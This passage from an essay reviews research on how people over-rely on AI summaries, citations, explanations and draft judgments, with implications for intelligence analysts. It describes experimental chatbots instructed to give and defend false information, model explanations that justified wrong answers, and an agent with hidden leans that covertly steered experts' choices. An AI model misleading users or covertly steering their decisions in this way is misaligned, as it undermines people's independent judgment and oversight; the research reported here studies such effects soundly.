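Even a modest error rate matters when a model condenses many documents. If each report independently had a 26% chance of losing its qualifiers, the bottom of the headline range, a digest of ten reports would have a 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or about 95%, chance of containing at least one overstatement. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best rate of 4%, the chance would be about a third. These figures are rough because a model does not treat the ten sources in a digest independently, and because intelligence reports differ from medical abstracts. A phrase such as "unknown reliability"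 may be easier for a model to preserve than a past tense.

### A crash summary without the crash

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied whether errors in AI summaries distort what people remember. They first measured how many errors such summaries contain, including dropped facts, using two 25-second clips made with the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. In each, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and meets the driver. The clips were nearly identical, but one junction had a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

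SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a blog post that describes the paper in detail, reports that the researchers gave each clip to ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite five times each. They asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words without speculation. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Each summary had between 7 and 21 errors, and on average the summaries omitted 51.6% of the details the researchers had classed as central.

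According to Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, ChatGPT and Gemini both left out about half the central details. Critical inaccuracies appeared in 30% of ChatGPT's summaries and all of Gemini's, but ChatGPT added information that was not in the source more often, in 70% of its summaries compared with 50% of Gemini's.

These error rates come from models interpreting video, which is a different task from summarizing a written report, and Flash-Lite is a lightweight model. The sample is also small, with twenty outputs about nearly the same clip. The result is more relevant to analysts who ask a model to describe drone footage. They could read 300 fluent words about traffic, weather and a pedestrian's yellow shirt without learning that anything had happened.

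### Eleven errors in a summary about sneezing

The question closest to an analyst's daily work is whether people catch errors when the source is in front of them. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, do three tasks with a chatbot built on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give false information and to stand by it if anyone objected.

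In one task, participants had 15 minutes to summarise a 700-word science article about sneezing, with the article and a chatbot side by side on the screen and no access to a search engine. Liu and colleagues had planted 11 errors in the chatbot's version that a reader could find only by attending to the context. For example, the article said that sneezing flushes out particulates, but the chatbot wrote that it flushes out cells. They then scored each participant by the share of the 11 errors that appeared in the finished summary, which is effectively an over-reliance rate.

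The researchers do not report the average score. They show the scores in a histogram and analyze what people with high and low scores did differently. "High" and "low" are relative to the other participants, so someone in the high group did not necessarily keep most of the errors. The researchers have released their dataset, so anyone could calculate the average.

That figure would need careful interpretation, because a participant who wrote a short summary might have dropped a false detail to save space, and the score would treat this the same as catching it. If two people each repeated 3 of the 11 errors, one could have corrected the remaining eight and the other could have left them out of a four-sentence summary. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to record whether the participant stated each seeded detail correctly, stated it wrongly or left it out.

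Liu and colleagues recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting on the chatbot page and the task page, and had usable logs from 70 people for the summary task. They cut these logs into short stretches and used software to group similar ones. Low scorers tended to scroll through the article with pauses before doing anything else, first doing so about 17 seconds into the task. This pattern never appeared in a group of high scorers. Several low scorers said they had an outline or an idea of the answer in mind before they turned to the chatbot.

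Near the end, the high scorers scrolled quickly to an obvious place on the page and pasted in a long block of text. Low scorers clicked on particular spots, deleted and retyped text, or wrote their own version and borrowed a few of the chatbot's sentences. One high scorer reported that after a rough review the chatbot's summary was "basically consistent with the article". The summary was largely consistent, but its errors were small details that a check for overall consistency could easily miss.

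In another job, planning a trip to Copenhagen, high scorers copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while low scorers did so one to three times. The third job was a quiz in which people ranked objects by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert. Only the quiz compared people's work with and without the chatbot, and their rankings were significantly worse with its misleading advice.

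The most worrying behaviour in the quiz came from nine high scorers who paused over the chatbot's ranking, typed and deleted, asked it follow-up questions, and then adopted its answer anyway. One question, prompted by the chatbot's reasoning about matches, was whether there is any air on the moon. One participant reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". These participants questioned the output, as trainers usually recommend, but they put their questions to the system that had made the mistake. An analyst who asks a model "are you sure about the brigades?" gets no new evidence about the brigades. Real models often change their answers when challenged, sometimes wrongly, so the seeded chatbot kept to its answers more than many would, but a changed answer is no better as evidence.

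Liu and colleagues caution that their findings are correlations, which other factors could explain. For example, someone who knows little about a subject may both paste more and miss more errors. The study's instructions also pushed participants towards the chatbot. They had to use it, had a time limit designed to make them need it, and knew that they might receive less money if they did not take the work seriously. Participants could reasonably have assumed that the researchers had supplied a working tool.

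Of the three experiments, this one most resembles an analyst's work, because participants had to write their own text under time pressure from a source and a machine summary with plausible errors. In other ways the task was far easier. The article was short enough to read in a few minutes, its subject was familiar, and it was correct. An analyst may have hundreds of pages, some of them false, and would have to choose which sentences to check. Analysts do, however, have professional training and put their names on what they write. The short summary also contained eleven errors, so anyone who caught one had good reason to look for more. Readers would not get that warning from a model that makes one error every few pages.

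### A false road sign, a day later

An analyst may feel safer having read the original reports before the summary. Sim, Eiger and Kohno tested a similar situation in the second half of their work. Volunteers recruited online watched one of the crash clips, read a ChatGPT summary of it 24 to 48 hours later, and then took a memory test. For about half of them, the summary named the wrong road sign, a yield sign where they had seen a stop sign or the reverse. The researchers analysed the answers of 328 people.

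Of those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read the misleading one. Random guessing between the two options would have scored about 50%. Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* notes that the researchers had told participants to answer from their memory of the video, not from the summary. Participants had not simply forgotten the clip, since 96.6% correctly recalled whether it was day or night.

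The first half of this work is mostly about facts the summaries dropped, and the experiment in the second half tested the effect of a single altered fact. As SmarterArticles points out, the researchers made the misleading summaries by editing model text so that it named the wrong sign. News coverage tends to conflate the two halves, implying that viewers forgot the collision because the summaries left it out. The experiment did not test that, and it is an open question whether a summary without the collision would make anyone doubt having seen it.

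The 39-point gap also somewhat overstates the harm. The comparison group read a correct summary, which may have reminded some people of a sign they had half forgotten, so the gap includes the benefit of an accurate summary as well as the harm of a false one. Comparing both groups with one that read no summary would separate the two effects.

Telling people that an AI had written the summary made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. ChatGPT wrote all the summaries, but the researchers told some participants that an AI had written them and others that a human transcriber had. Among participants misled by the summaries, TecnoAndroid reports 46.3% correct answers for those who believed the author was an AI and 43.4% for those who believed it was a human. People's trust in AI did not predict their answers either.

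Readers were about as easy to mislead with text they thought a person had written as with text labeled as AI-generated, which complicates the idea that the result is an instance of automation bias, or deference to machines in particular. The finding fits research from the 1970s by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues. In one of their experiments, people who saw slides of a car accident and then received false information about the road sign did worse on a later memory test. The distinction may make little practical difference to an agency, because a model can produce plausible errors in much greater numbers than a careless colleague can.

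Clubic presents the result as a problem for the European Union's AI Act, which expects the people who oversee high-risk systems to be aware of automation bias. That overstates the result, because Sim, Eiger and Kohno tested a label with the author's name, which is much less than an explanation of how machine text misleads people. Such an explanation reduced commission errors among Skitka's students, but a "Verify" label, which is closer to what Sim, Eiger and Kohno tested, did not.

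Analysts can face a similar delay between reading the sources and reading a summary. An analyst might read forty reports on Monday and a model's digest of them on Tuesday, and then write from a memory that mixes both. Having read the originals would then be a weak safeguard, since the analyst could sincerely recall seeing "two brigades have orders to move" in a report that was far more guarded. But an analyst can reopen the report, whereas the volunteers could not replay the clip, and following the summary was not foolish for someone with a faint memory of a road sign. The sign was also a background detail with no consequences for anyone, so participants had no reason to memorise it. People probably remember a detail better when their job depends on it.

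### When the reader sees only the summary

Many readers of summaries never see the source. In an experiment by Abeer Alessa and colleagues, described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original customer reviews of products such as headsets and radios or model summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, which means the summary readers were about 60% more likely to say they would buy.

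The researchers chose examples in which the summary drastically changed the framing, such as by making a negative review positive. The gap therefore shows how far readers move when a summary is badly slanted, and a typical summary would move them less. In the researchers' wider test, the models changed the sentiment of the text in 26.5% of cases. Even if all of those changes were as extreme as the chosen examples and pushed readers in the same direction, and the other summaries had no effect, the average shift would be only about 8 points.

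Coverage of this study also mixes two kinds of error. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* puts a 60% hallucination rate in its headline next to the purchase result. That rate comes from a separate test, in which models answered questions about real and fake news items that their training data did not cover, so it does not mean that 60% of the review summaries contained invented facts. The models were also weak by current standards: five open models with about 3 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the old GPT-3.5 Turbo.

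The slant arises because the models relied too much on the beginning of a text and left out nuances from further down. An intelligence report that opens with a striking claim and puts its doubts about the source in a closing comment would be very vulnerable to this. The researchers tried 18 methods of reducing the models' errors. Some worked for particular models in particular situations, but none worked everywhere, and some made the models less reliable in other ways.

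The purchase figures measure how a slanted summary affects readers, but they cannot show whether people fail to check summaries, because nobody in this experiment was able to check. The purchase was also hypothetical, and a mistake would have meant only a poor headset. But a slant can be harder to catch than a false statement even when the source is available, because every sentence in the summary may be true of some part of the review, leaving no single line to correct.

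Policymakers who query an agency's AI tool directly are in a similar position to these shoppers. An official who asks whether the neighbouring country is preparing to attack may see a paragraph that leads with the brigades and omits the rain, and is unlikely to open the forty reports behind it. An analyst would at least know that such reports usually include caveats, and might wonder why they were missing.

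## Source extracts, citations and the effort of checking

An official who will not open forty reports might still read one paragraph if the tool shows the right one beside the claim. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI summaries all show sources with their answers, as the AI search in the Munich exercise did. Showing sources catches errors only if the source supports the claim and somebody reads it, and the evidence gives reason to doubt both.

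### How a source ends up beside a claim

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program ranks the passages in a document collection by how well they match the question. Some programs count shared words and give rare ones more weight, while others compare meanings. The model then writes its answer from the best matches, and the system shows the reader links or extracts as support.

Retrieval improves answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT whether 200 claims were true. It was right about 59.5% of them alone and 78% when it also received ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim. But for nearly a fifth of the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked at least one sentence needed to judge the claim, so even someone who read them all would have had only part of the evidence.

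The links on the screen may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In the trust experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write each answer first, then put the answer into a search engine and attached the top results. Commercial systems usually search before they write, but they can visit pages that they never cite, so *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions against treating the displayed citations as a complete record of what a system retrieved. An analyst who has to describe the quality of the sources behind a judgment could therefore describe the wrong ones.

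The link between a claim and its source can fail in several ways. Suppose a tool generates the claim that two brigades will move to the border by Friday.

| What the reader sees as support | What is wrong | What it takes to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a report that does not exist | The citation is false | Clicking the link |
| "Two brigades returned from the border on Friday." | The passage is real but does not support the claim | Reading the extract carefully |
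| "Two brigades have orders to move to the border by Friday." | The extract omits the unknown reliability of the source and the chance that rain will cancel the move | Opening the full report |

The cut extract is the hardest to catch because it seems to match the claim.

Si and colleagues give an example of a real passage that does not support the claim. They had ChatGPT argue that the statement "only one spacecraft has visited Neptune" was false. ChatGPT cited proposals for future missions and concluded that more than one spacecraft had clearly visited. The proposals exist, but they don't show that a second spacecraft has visited. Because the researchers told ChatGPT to argue this side, the example illustrates the error but doesn't show how often it occurs.

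How often a chatbot cites sources is a poor guide to whether its answers are right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) audited six chatbots on questions about the news. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate (84.7%) but was right 93.7% of the time, while GPT-5 had a citation rate of 97.8% and was right 85% of the time. There was no significant correlation between citation rate and accuracy, although with only six models a moderate one could easily go undetected.

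### Passages compared with explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what kind of support helps people catch errors made by a data-extraction tool, which reads documents and fills in a table. They recruited 162 American adults online and randomly assigned 54 to each of three groups. Each participant judged 15 answers that the tool had supposedly extracted from three popular articles about threatened animals. The answers covered the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

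The model's own answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible false ones, which made up about 30% of the answers. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most words with the answer, and the third saw only a model-written explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
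| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the tool's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the groups reached similar accuracy in very different ways. The researchers show the detection of wrong answers only in a chart, but the over-reliance rate follows from the averages they print. If *a* is the share of answers accepted, *r* is accuracy, and 30% of the answers are wrong, then:

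over-reliance rate = (a − r + 0.3) / 0.6

People who read explanations accepted about 60% of wrong answers, calculated as (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6. This was more than twice the rate of people with the full article. The 60% is approximate because the 0.3 in the calculation is an average, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. People who read explanations were just as confident in their judgments as the other groups.

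Readers who saw the passages accepted no more wrong answers than readers with the whole article, and took about 28% less time. They also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain the proof. In intelligence work, wrongly rejecting a claim is usually the less serious mistake, because the analyst loses some time, whereas a wrongly accepted claim may reach a policymaker.

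The explanations did badly partly because of how the researchers produced them. They told the model to justify each answer, including the false ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. They told participants, however, that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants were often reading a defence of the answer when they thought they were reading a review. This is a realistic danger for an agency whose software rates its own drafts. But these participants could not open the article, so the experiment does not show how people behave when they have both the explanation and the evidence.

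The groups were about equally accurate on short facts such as the location, but differed on answers that drew together several parts of an article. On those answers, readers of the full article were significantly more accurate than readers of explanations. They also scored higher than readers of passages, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In one example, the article reported that feeding predators elsewhere had cut the share of nests they raided from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The false version gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

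Irons and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, but it makes sense. One paragraph can confirm where a study took place, while a reader needs most of the article to judge whether a summary of its findings is fair. Most of what analysts write is summaries of this sort, so the good result for passages may not carry over to their work. The participants also had no stake in the accuracy of a table about wildlife, and the researchers expect that professionals might be less willing to accept the explanations.

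The same weakness had already appeared in 2023. Si and colleagues had 80 online workers, in five groups of 16, judge 20 claims each. The claims came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool readers. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments for three of the groups.

| | No help | Ten Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
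| Claims that ChatGPT got right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Claims that ChatGPT got wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Minutes per claim | not given | 2.53 | 1.01 |

People shown a wrong explanation of a claim misjudged the claim 65% of the time. People without any help misjudged the same claims 51% of the time, so the claims were already hard and the explanation added about 14 points. Irons and colleagues had no group that judged the facts without seeing the tool's answers, so it is unclear how much of their 60% was due to the tool.

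As a rough estimate from the table, passages become the better choice when more than about 30% of explanations are wrong. Accuracy was 8 points higher with explanations than with passages when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points lower when it was wrong. In this experiment 22% of explanations were wrong, which is why the overall scores look the same. With a much better model, explanations would lead to higher average accuracy despite the over-reliance.

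Si and colleagues tried two remedies for over-reliance. One showed ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side, and the other showed the passages and the explanation together, with citations linking them. Both reduced over-reliance, but neither made workers more accurate than the passages alone did. Some workers who had trusted a wrong explanation said its quotations from the passages had convinced them, even where the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

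### How often people open the source

Irons and colleagues discarded responses from participants who had not opened the supporting text, so their results cover only people who opened it. Few people do so outside the laboratory. For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI-written summary, which Google calls an AI Overview, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

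The 1% is weak evidence about work in which an error has serious consequences, because many people were presumably looking up something trivial. But people also open few sources when a researcher asks them to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and tracked their mouse movements. The students clicked ChatGPT's references most, at a rate of about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, and often agreed with an answer without looking at its references. Twelve students are too few for a reliable rate, and some may have known the answers already.

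A large number of sources also discourages checking. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) found that ChatGPT gave an average of about 7 citations per answer, Google's summaries 12 and Perplexity 16. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found an average of 27 for ChatGPT, rising to 37 when the question ended with a request to list sources. If each citation took 33 seconds to check, the average time with passages in the Australian experiment, 16 citations would take about nine minutes and 37 would take about twenty.

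People trust an answer more when it has citations, whether or not they open them. Ding and colleagues had 303 people ask their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five links. For part of the group, the researchers replaced the links with random ones from other people's questions.

Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with links more than answers without them, and that five links raised trust no more than one did. Random links also raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had links, just under 10%. The researchers counted hovering over a link, which displayed its web address, as a check, so participants must have read a source for an even smaller share of answers.

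Checking seemed to remove the extra trust that random links gave an answer. When people had checked the random links, their trust in the answers averaged 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no links. But suspicious people may check more, so this comparison cannot show that checking lowered their trust. Random links are also easy to spot, such as a cookery site's address beside an answer about the moon. A badly matched intelligence extract would probably concern the right country and month, so a reader would not notice the mismatch at a glance.

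Making sources easier to glance at can reduce how much people read them. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote short essays on policy questions with an AI assistant that showed each of them about 26 citations. In one layout, hovering over a citation showed a preview with the source's title and a snippet of text. In another, the full list of sources was hidden behind a button. People with previews opened a source 1.2 times on average and read for 23 seconds in total, while people with the hidden list opened one 4.5 times and read for 69 seconds.

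*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared similar layouts and found the same pattern, with 0.32 clicks per person for previews and 0.85 for the hidden list. People probably stop at the preview because it shows them whether the source is about the right subject, but it doesn't show the text just outside the snippet. He and Liu also required everyone to cite at least four sources, so people without that rule would probably look at sources even less.

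### When rejecting an answer means more work

An analyst who catches an error may then have to find out what is true and rewrite the sentence. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra effort affects what people report. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI". The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, modelling the errors on those of real language models. Half of the workers only had to mark a wrong suggestion as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right figure.

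Workers who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. The result supports the idea that people avoid extra work, but these workers' overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The scoring covered seven tables, four of them with wrong suggestions, so the drop in false alarms must have outweighed the rise in missed errors. Perhaps some workers looked for the right figure, found that it matched the suggestion and changed their minds.

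An agency that required a written correction for every rejected sentence might see the same trade-off, with fewer needless objections, which would look like an improvement, but more false statements in finished reports. Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge whether the machine is right and others make the corrections. A reviewer who only has to write "doubtful" in the margin has less reason to let a questionable sentence pass.

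The kind of error made a much larger difference than the rule. Workers caught 82% of figures with altered digits and about 77% of figures that appeared in the table but belonged to another year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Workers with unfavourable attitudes to AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate, even though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make workers more careful afterwards.

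### Does cheap checking get done?

These results bear on the argument that people check a machine's answer when checking takes much less effort than doing the task themselves. If checking takes almost as long as the task, the tool saves little time, so a busy person either trusts the answer or ignores the tool. If checking takes a few seconds, there is little reason to skip it. On this view, over-reliance is more a sensible way to save effort than a blind spot, and making checking easier would reduce it.

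A reader following this logic would check when

p × s × L > c

where *p* is the chance, in the reader's own estimate, that the claim is wrong, *s* is the chance that the check would reveal an error, *L* is the cost of letting the error through and *c* is the effort of checking. Suppose an analyst thinks a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check would catch the error 80% of the time, and a mistake would cost two hours of rework. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 120, or 4.8 minutes. The analyst should read an extract that takes half a minute but not spend 20 minutes tracing the claim through a long report.

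The experiment with 2,784 workers fits the argument, because people reported fewer errors when each report took more effort. The Australian results also fit, if checking means having a real chance to find the error. Explanations were the quickest support to read, but *s* was low because many of them defended the wrong answer. Participants did not notice this and reported as much trust in the explanations as other groups did in the passages and full articles.

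The rarely clicked links are harder to explain, since few checks take less effort than one click. The argument can still hold if people think errors are very unlikely or don't much care about them. Ding and colleagues' result suggests how people could come to think errors are unlikely: a citation makes checking easier, but it also makes the answer look more trustworthy, so people see less need to check. Suppose a citation cuts the analyst's check from 20 minutes to 30 seconds but lowers the suspected chance of error from 5% to 0.5%. The check is then worth only 29 seconds of the analyst's time, so the analyst still skips it.

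High stakes do not reliably make people check either. Courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers over AI-generated filings with invented citations, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) of research on whether people notice false answers from tools that an organisation provides. Looking up a case takes a few minutes and the penalty can damage a career, but these lawyers evidently had not looked up theirs. They are not a representative sample, since lawyers who checked did not make the news. Beck and colleagues also offered half their workers a bonus for being in the most accurate tenth of that half. The bonus made no meaningful difference, but it was only 75 pence.

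Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between skepticism, which is recognising that an answer may need checking; verification, which is checking it against another source; and reliance, which is letting it affect the decision. A reader can fail at any of these points, by never suspecting a wrong answer, by checking it without finding the error, or by using it despite having doubts.

All 18 studies in their main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined skepticism. This makes the argument too easy to defend, because a supporter can explain any failure to check by saying that people must have thought an error unlikely. Researchers could test it properly by asking people how likely each claim is to be wrong, varying the effort of opening the source, and seeing whether the two together predict who opens it.

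The review gives some support for making checks easier. People tended to rely less on wrong answers when they saw cited sources or inconsistencies, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. General warnings that AI makes mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, probably because people then know which claims to check. For an intelligence tool, "this system often leaves out how reliable a source is" would be more useful than "check important information".

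Easy checks also do little against omission errors, because extracts exist only for claims the machine has made. Claims that something is absent are almost as difficult to handle. For the air-strike question in the Munich exercise, checking the answer "none" would have taken as much work as doing the task without the machine.

Experts make omission errors too. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), specialists marked up text using suggested labels. Most accepted only 10 to 20% of the incorrect suggestions, far below the rates for untrained people reading explanations, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. But where the system made no suggestion, the typical specialist marked 58% of the items that needed marking, compared with 74% for specialists who worked without suggestions. In the exit survey, the specialists with suggestions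 reported the opposite effect.

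## Draft judgments and recommendations

Analysts can check a summary against the reports behind it, even if they rarely do, but they may have nothing to check a draft judgment against. If a model writes "A test in the next three months is likely", no document in the collection can confirm or refute the sentence, and the outcome will come too late to help. Even then, the analyst would learn little about whether the estimate was accurate, because a test could occur whether its probability was 30% or 70%.

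A draft also rests on choices that its wording does not reveal. Suppose fuel has reached the test range ten times before, and a launch followed within three months seven times. An analyst who starts from that record puts the chance of a test at about 70%, which Directive 203 calls "likely". Suppose also that the range has cancelled its technicians' leave ten times, and a launch followed only three times. An analyst who starts from that record puts the chance at about 30%, or "unlikely". Either starting point is defensible. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about data and software work, points out that a review that looks only for errors will miss such a choice, because the choice isn't an error.

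Whoever writes first therefore has an advantage. People who have heard a first figure or proposal tend to adjust it and argue over details, and seldom look for an answer from scratch. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect, called anchoring, in 1974. Experience may not protect people from it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave real estate agents listings with altered prices. The agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, anchored on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it.

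### Advice set by a coin flip

*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, questions the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish whether one thing caused another. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. They had to estimate how an advisory programme had affected farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend extending or ending the programme.

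Along the way, participants faced four choices of method, each with two defensible options. For each participant, separate coin flips decided which option the agent would favour (its "lean") on each choice and on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for its side, not alter the data, and change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The researchers did not tell participants about the leans, and no participant guessed.

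| Choice | The two options | Participants who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or crop yield per hectare | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or every farm equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Adjusted levels, or change over time compared with other farms | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | The whole membership, or enrolled farms only | 81% |

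These details can decide the result. In an invented example where the programme raises yields per hectare by 5% and operating costs by 4%, yield per unit of cost rises by only about 1%. The task's threshold for a worthwhile gain is 3–4%, so the programme would pass on yield per hectare and fail on yield per unit of cost, even though both calculations are correct.

Overall, participants took the agent's side in 86% of these decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's lean therefore moved the share choosing a given option by 72 points (86 minus 14). The rates for individual choices, from Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, differ by only five or six people from highest to lowest, so they are a poor guide to which kinds of decision people give up most readily.

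In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and many participants probably had no opinion yet. But when participants had already taken a side, they switched in 60% of cases if the agent favoured the other side and in 6% if it agreed with them. The 6% is a rough estimate of how often people change their minds anyway during an analysis, so the agent accounts for most of the 60%.

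It did this without deceiving anyone about the data. According to KIberblick, the researchers attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option". It rarely explained why a competent specialist might prefer the alternative. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked what else they could do.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a weaker effect. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of the analysts recommended extending it, against 36% when the agent favoured the opposite. The main model, which adjusts for some participant characteristics, gives an effect of 17 percentage points with p = 0.069. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* adds that the unadjusted comparison gives p = 0.037 and that both values come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test of the main model would give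 about 0.14. With roughly 25 people in each group, the data are compatible with no effect and with an effect of 40 points.

By this stage the analysts had their own numbers and a threshold to compare them with, which may explain why a direct recommendation influenced them less. However, the agent had already influenced how they produced those numbers. Using only the four leans on method, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, an agency that reserves the final judgment for a person but leaves the earlier steps to software would be letting the software largely determine that judgment.

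### Whose reasons were they?

Afterwards the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Several news reports describe the 15% as people who admitted taking their arguments from the AI, but according to the paper's abstract it includes everyone who mentioned the agent, so the share who credited it with an argument may be lower.

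The 77% is weaker evidence of borrowing than it looks, because there are a limited number of good reasons for measuring yield per hectare, and an analyst who made that choice alone might well give the same ones. Near-verbatim repetition is stronger evidence. Either way, the written justification did not help anyone see how the decision was made, because a borrowed reason reads the same as one the analyst worked out.

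The analysts' own impressions were not a reliable guide to the agent's influence either. In the closing survey, 52% of respondents rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, but the agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced those who credited it. People who followed the agent's lean every time were as confident as everyone else and, like the estate agents, had professional explanations for choices the agent had influenced.

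Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Turner wants to be able to explain, before signing an analysis, how its conclusions might change under the alternatives. An intelligence supervisor could ask analysts for the same explanation, for example with "What would you have written if you had started from the cancelled leave?" An analyst who has thought the matter through can answer, but one who has adopted a draft may not be able to.

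The trial also points to a gap in Directive 203. An analyst could label the choice of past cases as an assumption, as the directive requires, without knowing that the choice came from the model.

### Deference without a proven mistake

These results don't give an over-reliance rate, because neither option was wrong. The 86% measures deference, and TecnoAndroid fairly objects that following a sensible argument for a reasonable method is not in itself a failure. A busy analyst who sees two equally good methods loses nothing by taking the one a colleague suggests.

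Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* relays the researchers' concern that teams using the same model could reach similar conclusions because they share its preferences, without evaluating the question independently. Models have such preferences even without hidden instructions. In a check where the agent was assigned no lean, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

Using the same model can make analysts agree much more often. Without a model, two analysts in different agencies who were each equally likely to choose either option would match on all four choices about 6% of the time (one in sixteen). If both use a model with the same leans and each follows it in 86% of decisions, they match on any one choice 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²) and on all four about 33% of the time. A policymaker who saw the two agencies agree would take it as corroboration, though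 much of the agreement would come from both analysts following the same model.

It is uncertain how far the 86% applies to ordinary work. The researchers deliberately strengthened the leans to measure them, and an agent that mentions a preference in passing may persuade fewer people. The study used only one task, with artificial data. The participants knew their methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had no more than two years' professional experience in analysis. An analyst who has followed one country's missile programme for a decade has more knowledge to judge a draft against, although the results for the estate agents are a reason not to rely on that.

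Anthropic also ran the study on its own product. Two of the three authors work there and the third is in its fellows programme. The result casts doubt on how well experts oversee these tools, so it is hard to see as advertising. But a company chooses which questions it asks about its own agent, and the finding would be more convincing if an outside group repeated it with several companies' models. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That matters little for a 72-point effect but more for the final recommendation, where the choice of statistical model determines whether the p-value is above or below 0.05.

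The agent may also have helped considerably. Eleven further analysts who chose to work without it took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used it, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. The 11 had less experience on average, so the difference can't all be attributed to the agent, but the unaided judgment that people want to protect was still often poor.

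### Fewer people answer "I don't know"

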